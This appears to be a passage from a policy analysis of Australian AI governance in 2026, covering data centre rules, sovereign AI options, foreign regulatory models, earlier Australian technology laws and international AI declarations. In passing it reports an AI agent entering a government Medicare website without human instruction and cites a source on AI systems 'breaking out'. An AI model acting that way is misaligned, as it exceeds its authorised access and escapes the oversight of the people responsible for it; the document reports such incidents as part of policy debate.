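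Singapore's experience supports the majority's concern about lost investment. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and many operators built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, before it resumed approvals in 2022 with stricter standards. Ireland's experience supports Pocock's wish to have the rules first. It let the industry grow until data centres used more than a fifth of its metered electricity. Its regulator did not settle rules until December 2025 that require new data centres to bring their own generation or storage and match most of their use with additional Irish renewables.

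Australia has time to write rules without halting all development, because its share is far below Ireland's and a data centre takes years to build and fill. The majority's approach could work if every new approval required the company to meet the standards once they exist. Otherwise companies would have good reason to get approved before then, and Pocock's pause would be safer.

### Whether Australia needs AI of its own

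Sovereign AI capability is a country's ability to build, run or control AI systems without depending on foreign suppliers. In Recommendation 4, the 2024 Senate committee asked for more financial and other support for this capability, focused on fields where Australia already has an advantage and on First Nations perspectives. The International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI* includes the recommendation in its summary of the report.

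In its April 2026 response, the Australian Government agreed with the general idea. It named computer vision, AI evaluation, smart sensors and field robotics as strengths, and saw a niche in products for health care, farming and advanced manufacturing. It listed A$362 million in research grants, A$47 million to train graduates, and A$1 billion in investment for critical technologies, including AI. A new "AI Accelerator" would fund partnerships between businesses and researchers in 2026 and 2027. None of these programs would fund a model that competes with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

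The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) argues that treating sovereignty as all or nothing leaves most countries feeling powerless. The institute assessed Australia on 103 AI capabilities so that the government could decide which ones it needed to control. For the models themselves, Australia has three options.

| Option | What Australia would control | What it would still depend on |
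|---|---|---|
| Train a national model | The model and the data behind it | Foreign chips |
| Adapt an open model, which anyone can download | Its own copy, which no supplier can switch off | Foreign chips, and the developer for better versions |
| Buy access from frontier companies | Whatever the contract provides | The company and its government |

A small country can train its own model. Swiss universities released one called Apertus in 2025, with its training data and methods open to inspection. It gave Switzerland skills and a model it understands, but it was far less capable than the leading models. An Australian version could be useful for First Nations languages, where the community might want a say over the data, but it would be a poor tool for finding flaws in government software.

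Singapore took the cheaper course with SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, and built the later ones on open models from American and Chinese companies. Adapting a model costs a small fraction of training one from scratch. The drawback for Australia is that the strongest open models are Chinese, and in February 2025 the government banned the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from its systems. Agencies could still use weaker open models from elsewhere for routine work.

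Buying access gives Australia the best models straight away. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, told the joint committee in September that the leading American models were "several leagues ahead" of their competitors. Her agency already had access to the most advanced models, but only through a digital connection to the United States. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports that Chris Crozier, the defence department's AI chief, objected to relying on overseas technology because someone could "have a bad day and turn it off".

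Local companies see the government's own purchasing as a fourth source of capability. They told the inquiry that the government should build Australian AI from the ground up, not rely on American companies to train models here. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that they wanted agencies to buy Australian even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. These agreements limit how far agencies can favour local suppliers, though they generally allow exceptions for essential security. The witnesses stood to gain from such contracts, but a first large customer can help a young company more than a research grant, and the government needs to buy AI anyway.

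All of these options need computing power. Experts quoted in International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) said weak investment in domestic supercomputers and reliance on foreign cloud services could undermine the country's AI development and national security. Canada announced a C$2 billion program for domestic AI computing in 2024. The joint committee's reserved capacity could be a cheaper substitute if companies have to provide it as a condition of building data centres.

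For most government work, buying the best models and keeping open ones on Australian servers as a backup looks more sensible than building a national model. The backup would be less capable, but it would still work if a supplier withdrew.

### Whether hosting gives Australia leverage

Supporters of hosting frontier companies say it would give Australia influence over them. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* (2026) called hosting them the best way for Australia to shape its own future, and warned that the opportunity would not last. Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary at PM&C, told the joint committee that the government wanted "access and influence". He expected police to find it easier to discuss dangerous misuse with companies that trained their models in Australia. Pocock dismisses this promise of influence as unrealistic.

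Some of the officials' evidence supports measures narrower than training models in Australia. Bradshaw's worry about the American connection is a reason to run a copy of the model in Australia, which a company could do without training one there. Helen Wilson of the industry department said that training would bring talented Australians home, but also that the AI Safety Institute had already hired Australians from Silicon Valley, before any frontier company trained in Australia. Australia could also get its security agencies early access without local training, by making it a condition of selling to Australians.

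Hosting also would not protect Australia from an American government order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, because a model on a server in Sydney would still belong to an American company. Local hosting protects against a cut cable, but it protects against a political decision only if Australia holds a copy that it is allowed to run independently. Companies guard their best models too closely to offer that readily.

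Australia has some bargaining power before a company builds, because it can refuse permission. The Treasurer can also attach enforceable conditions when approving a foreign investor. But companies can threaten to go elsewhere, and they held most of the leverage in the July copyright dispute that Stanciuc described.

Once a company has built a data centre, bargaining power could shift towards Australia. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain", in which a host country gains power over a mining company once the company has invested in a mine it cannot move. This applies only partly to data centres. The building and its grid connection have to stay, but the company can copy a finished AI model to another country in hours. The chips, which account for much of the cost, can also be moved. They lose most of their value within a few years, so a company that disliked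 new Australian rules could stop replacing them.

*Technologies at the Frontier*, from the blog geomastery, draws a similar conclusion about ownership, arguing that infrastructure depreciates while the assets built on top of it grow in value, and that Australia would still rely on foreign chips. That is a good reason to prefer conditions that leave Australia with lasting benefits, such as trained people or research that Australians own.

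A condition reserving computing capacity would be easier to enforce than one granting influence, because officials can measure capacity. If a 200-megawatt data centre had to set aside 5 per cent, Australian researchers and start-ups would have 10 megawatts to share, enough for thousands of advanced chips. The condition would also have to cover replacement hardware, or researchers and start-ups could be left with the oldest machines.

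## Whether Australia should follow other countries' rules or write its own

Any condition Australia sets for a foreign AI company adds to the rules that company already follows elsewhere. How much it adds depends on what those rules require and whether Australians benefit from them. The table lists the main foreign rules as of early December 2026 and the Australian position each most resembles.

| Place | Main instrument | Who it binds | Status | Closest Australian position |
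|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Makers and business users of AI, including foreign firms that sell there | In force in part; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | The 2024 guardrails and the Senate committee's AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Five principles for existing regulators | No company directly | No AI Act | The National AI Plan |
| United States, federal | Voluntary framework and White House accord | Nobody by statute; six companies signed the accord | Safety teams and auditors due by 31 December | The AI Safety Institute's agreements with developers |
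| United States, states | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | California's in force; the others start in January 2027 | The six proposed frontier duties |
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | In force; a broader AI bill lapsed in 2025 | The promised law on automated government decisions |
| Japan | AI law of 2025 | Companies, which must cooperate with national policy | In force, without penalties | The National AI Plan |
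| South Korea | AI Basic Act | AI companies, with more duties for high-impact uses | In force since January 2026; no fines in the first year | The Senate committee's AI Act |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and testing software | Nobody, apart from narrow laws such as one on election deepfakes | In use | The voluntary guidance |
| New Zealand | Existing laws and a 2025 strategy | Nobody new | No AI Act | The Productivity Commission's advice |
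| China | Separate rules for algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Companies serving the public in mainland China | In force | None |
| Australia | Existing laws and the National AI Plan | Everyone, under general law | Bill on frontier duties planned for 2027 | – |

### China's rules

China has no general AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has led the writing of rules for one kind of service at a time. Since 2022, companies that recommend videos or products by algorithm have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023 and rules on generative AI that August. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label and a hidden marker in the file.

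The generative AI rules are the most demanding. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must use lawful training data, respect intellectual property and keep the chatbot's answers in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register before launch. Under official guidance from 2024, a company should test its chatbot using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. Research and internal business use are exempt from these rules.

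Some of these duties resemble Australian ones. The 2024 guardrails included detectable AI content and a check before release, and the Digital Duty of Care requires platforms to let users turn off their algorithms. The registrations also show that companies and officials can complete hundreds of checks before launch, which the industry department was unsure Australia could staff. But a test for forbidden political answers needs little more than a list of questions, so China's experience is a poor guide to how much work it takes to test a model for hacking ability. An Australian law that assessed chatbots on their political answers would probably also breach the constitution's protection of political communication.

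### How the Australian reports used foreign examples

In 2024 the industry department and the Senate committee cited Europe and Canada as evidence that comparable countries were writing AI laws. Canada's bill lapsed within weeks of the committee's report, and Europe later postponed its duties for high-risk AI. The department had suggested two possible computing thresholds for general-purpose models. The higher one, 10^26 calculations, was also in an executive order by President Joe Biden that required developers of larger models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California then adopted the same figure in a state law, so an Australian bill that used it would still have a foreign counterpart.

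The Productivity Commission used foreign examples to argue the other way. As evidence that countries had reached no consensus, it said that 49 per cent of OECD output came from places without an AI-specific law and 35 per cent from places with a broad one. But by its own classification, 23 of the 38 OECD members had a broad AI law and 14, including the United States at the federal level, had none. The two measures differ mainly because the American economy is so large. The 46 US states that the Commission listed as having no AI law produce about a quarter of the OECD's output, which is more than half of the 49 per cent.

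Weighting countries by output is reasonable for finding out which rules global companies face, because companies care about market size, but it is less useful for finding out what most parliaments have decided. The count of countries is also misleading, since 22 of the 23 are EU members that share a single law, which took years to negotiate and mostly did not apply when the Commission reported.

The Commission's figures also went out of date quickly. New York's governor signed that state's frontier law ten days after the Commission delivered its report, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Counting both would move about 4 per cent of OECD output from the group with no AI law to the group with a narrow one. That would not have changed the Commission's conclusion that no consensus existed, but it weakens the impression that leaving AI companies to general law was the normal choice, because the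 new state laws cover the same companies that Australia now wants to regulate.

### Whether to be a "regulation taker"

A small country that imports most of a product often accepts the rules of the countries that make it. The Productivity Commission thinks Australia has good reasons to be a "regulation taker" of this kind for AI. Most of the AI that Australians use comes from overseas, and most Australian producers want to sell to foreign customers. If Australia's rules differ from those of the larger markets, a foreign company has to do extra work for a small number of customers, and an Australian exporter has to comply with two sets of rules.

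Because the major economies disagree, the Commission advised Australia to add as little as possible to what they require, and to argue for its interests in international forums that try to agree on standards. It did not mean that Australia should copy whichever law came first. The advice is easier to follow on technical tests than on questions of principle. For example, Europe gives people a right to refuse some uses of their data and the United States generally does not, so no Australian rule could match both.

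The Human Technology Institute in Sydney replied to the Commission's draft in September 2025 (Davis, Sacher and Santow, 2025, *Submission to the Productivity Commission*). It agreed that Australia should align with other countries as far as possible, but objected to relying on their rules to protect Australians. Global companies used to change their products everywhere to comply with EU law, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", but according to the institute Australians can no longer count on it. Its main example was Meta, which told the Australian Parliament that European users could opt out of having their data used to train its AI. Australians could not, because no Australian law required Meta to let them.

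The institute also said that many small Australian companies sell nothing overseas, so foreign rules don't apply to them. It added that when large markets have different rules, Australian firms cannot tell which ones they will eventually have to meet, so some delay investment or guess which rules to design their products for.

The Meta example shows that a company will withhold a protection from Australians if the law lets it. It is weaker evidence that Australia needs an AI Act, because the European right to object comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Parliament could give Australians the same right by amending the Privacy Act.

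Each side is right about a different kind of rule. Some protections are built into the product, and a company that sells one model worldwide cannot easily limit them to one country. If California's law leads a developer to protect its unreleased models from theft, Australians are safer too. Other protections depend on where the customer lives. A company can show an opt-out button or give reasons for a decision in France but not in Australia.

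This distinction suggests that some of the six duties proposed for frontier companies would add more than others. Australians already get most of the benefit of security controls, risk management and published frameworks, because American states and the EU require versions of them. Duplicating those rules would mainly add the power to punish a company in Australia. A duty to report incidents would add more, because a developer that reports to California or the EU does not have to tell the Australian government. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. Access for Australian testers also depends on Australian law or the companies' goodwill.

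If the Sydney company that makes software for scoring job applicants sells only to Australian supermarkets, no foreign rule will make it test for bias. If it also sells in Germany, it will have to test the software from December 2027, and Australian applicants will probably benefit because the company has little reason to maintain two versions. But they won't be told that software scored them, because the duty to tell applicants falls on the German employer.

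Protections built into a product for one country can be unwelcome in another. Chinese developers train their models to pass the political tests described above, so the models may avoid the same subjects when people in Australia download and use them.

The institute proposed a framework law with common definitions, a process for assessing risk and a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is legally liable for its effects. The presumption is one rule Australia could write without burdening foreign developers. It would help a rejected applicant by making the supermarket chain show why it should not be liable, and the developer of the underlying model would not have to change anything.

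Australia already combines foreign standards with its own law in other fields. Its design rules for cars accept many United Nations vehicle standards, so manufacturers that have met those standards don't have to repeat the work. An Australian AI law could accept the framework a company wrote for California or the tests it ran for the EU, and require separate documents only for extra requirements, such as a report to the Australian government. That would remove most of the duplication the Commission worries about. It would also tie Australian law to foreign laws that may change. California's, for example, could face a court challenge, because in December 2025 Trump ordered his Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

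### Two rules that Australia wrote first

Australia has twice passed laws on technology companies before any larger country had a comparable one. The more recent law set a minimum age for social media. Stark (2026), in *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible*, compares it with the proposed AI duties and asks whether those duties can work.

Parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021 to make large platforms pay for news. The Treasurer can designate a platform, which must then negotiate with news publishers. If they cannot agree, each side names a final price and arbitrators choose one of the two. Because neither side knows which price the arbitrators would choose, both have a reason to make a moderate offer and settle.

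Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Facebook blocked news there for about a week and cut off the pages of some health departments and emergency services. The government then amended the bill so that, before designating a platform, the Treasurer had to consider any deals it had already made. Google and Facebook signed more than 30 deals without any Treasurer having to designate either company. Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator at the time, said the deals were worth more than A$200 million a year.

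The payments depended on the companies wanting to keep news. In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. Designating Meta might not have helped, because it had responded to a similar Canadian law, passed in 2023, by removing news from its services there indefinitely. In December 2024 the Australian government instead proposed a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, and could reduce by paying publishers.

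The code transferred a large amount of money for about three years, but it also showed that a company can stop the regulated activity without leaving the country. AI companies can do the same. In 2024 Meta held back some of its new AI models from the EU and Apple delayed several AI features there, and both blamed European rules. If companies will do that in a market of 450 million people, some may do it in Australia, which has 28 million. The government has circulated the option of a quota of copyright deals, which carries the same risk because a company that dislikes the terms can keep training overseas.

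The minimum age law passed in November 2024 and took effect on 10 December 2025. Social media companies must take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, or face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The law does not penalise children or parents. In January 2026 the government said that companies had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the figure must include many duplicate or unused accounts and does not measure how many children stopped using social media. Enforcement has been difficult, as the August investigations of Facebook and TikTok indicate, and it will take years to establish whether children are better off.

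No major company left Australia over the law, however, and Denmark and Malaysia announced similar limits. When other countries copy a rule, companies can comply more cheaply in Australia because they can use the same age checks in each market. Australia faced the early difficulties, including uncertainty about which checks work, but it also influenced other governments.

This precedent partly supports the government's hope of leading on AI. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White quotes Albanese as wanting "to influence how the world tackles this challenge". Albanese's July release, *AI in Australia's interests*, had already said that the planned standards for large data centres and AI training would be the first that any government had legislated. But both earlier laws governed services that companies offered and earned money from in Australia,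 while several of the frontier duties would govern how a laboratory in San Francisco develops a model. Australian officials will find that harder to check than whether a 13-year-old can open an account.

### Pressure from American trade policy

Most of the companies these laws affect are American, and the United States government has treated foreign technology rules as a trade issue. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations burdened American technology companies. That August he threatened such countries with further tariffs and limits on American chip exports. The US Trade Representative has listed Australia's news code among foreign trade barriers. In November 2025 the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee asked Australia's eSafety Commissioner to testify about her powers over American companies.

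The threat to restrict chips matters more for AI than a tariff would, because every plan to train or run models in Australia relies on American hardware. A tariff would fall on beef or steel exporters, who are not involved in the AI debate but have influence with ministers.

Such pressure worked on Canada, which dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Australia has so far given up less. It kept the minimum age law, and in November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care despite objections from an American think tank. Ministers gave other reasons for dropping the 2024 guardrails, and there is no public evidence that trade concerns caused the decision. Australia was better placed than Canada to resist because it sends a much smaller share of its exports to the United States.

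The 2005 free trade agreement between Australia and the United States is another constraint, since it generally forbids Australia from treating American digital products less favourably than its own. The legal duties on frontier AI companies would apply to any company that met the definition, so they would not formally discriminate, but nearly all the companies covered would be American or Chinese. A definition based on computing power would be easier to defend than a list of named companies.

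American officials also have less reason to object than they did in 2025. The White House has asked the same companies to hire outside auditors, and three states require safety frameworks or audits by law. If Australia's duties stay close to those requirements, American officials would find it awkward to call them a trade barrier. This is a practical reason, even for people who want strict rules, to follow the Commission's advice to add little. The copyright and data centre proposals have no American model, so American officials are more likely to object to them.

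### Standards, safety institutes and declarations

Australia also tries to influence the rules that other countries will follow. The Australian Government's reply to the Senate committee, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists partnership on global norms as a government policy, with the aim of embedding Australian values in those norms. After the Medicare breach, PM&C recommended that officials take part in more international initiatives and expert forums, and called for cooperation to strengthen standards and oversight.

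This work has affected businesses most directly through technical standards. According to the Productivity Commission, the industry department based its voluntary guardrails on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and on the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The ten guardrails were therefore less Australian in origin than the debate about them suggested, and a company that followed the international standard would already have done much of what was needed to follow them. Standards Australia, a non-government body, represents the country on the committee that writes the international standards. But Australia has no vote in the European bodies writing the standards that will support the EU's AI Act. If companies build their systems to the European standards to avoid EU fines, Australia's influence on the international ones will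 matter less.

Governments have also set up a network of AI safety institutes to share methods of testing models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* names Australia as one of the network's ten founding members, which also include the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan. Australia joined in 2024, more than a year before it announced its own institute. The network has no power over companies, but Australia can gain testing skills from it, and perhaps early warning of a dangerous model from a member with better access.

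China is not among the ten founding members, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. In that declaration, 28 countries, including Australia, and the EU agreed that the most advanced AI poses risks across borders. Australia also signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. At India's summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with voluntary commitments.

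The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a narrower text, followed on 9 November 2026, the day before Albanese announced the frontier duties. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed. The text sets no deadlines, so companies commit to less than Australia's proposed duties would require. The shared alerts could still help Australia, because a laboratory that had signed might send a warning before any Australian deadline took effect.

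The Medicare breach gave Australia an unusual chance to be heard internationally. Albanese disclosed it in September while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, notes that on the same day, AI developers told the Security Council that frontier models needed safeguards. She describes the breach as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. Two months later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

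It is doubtful that countries will meet that timetable, given how little the existing declarations require. If they do, negotiations would run through 2027, when Australian ministers plan to legislate. A country that already had a working definition of a frontier company and a reporting deadline could propose them to the other negotiators. Ministers could leave those details to regulations, which are quicker to change than an Act, so that Australia could adopt an international definition if one emerged.
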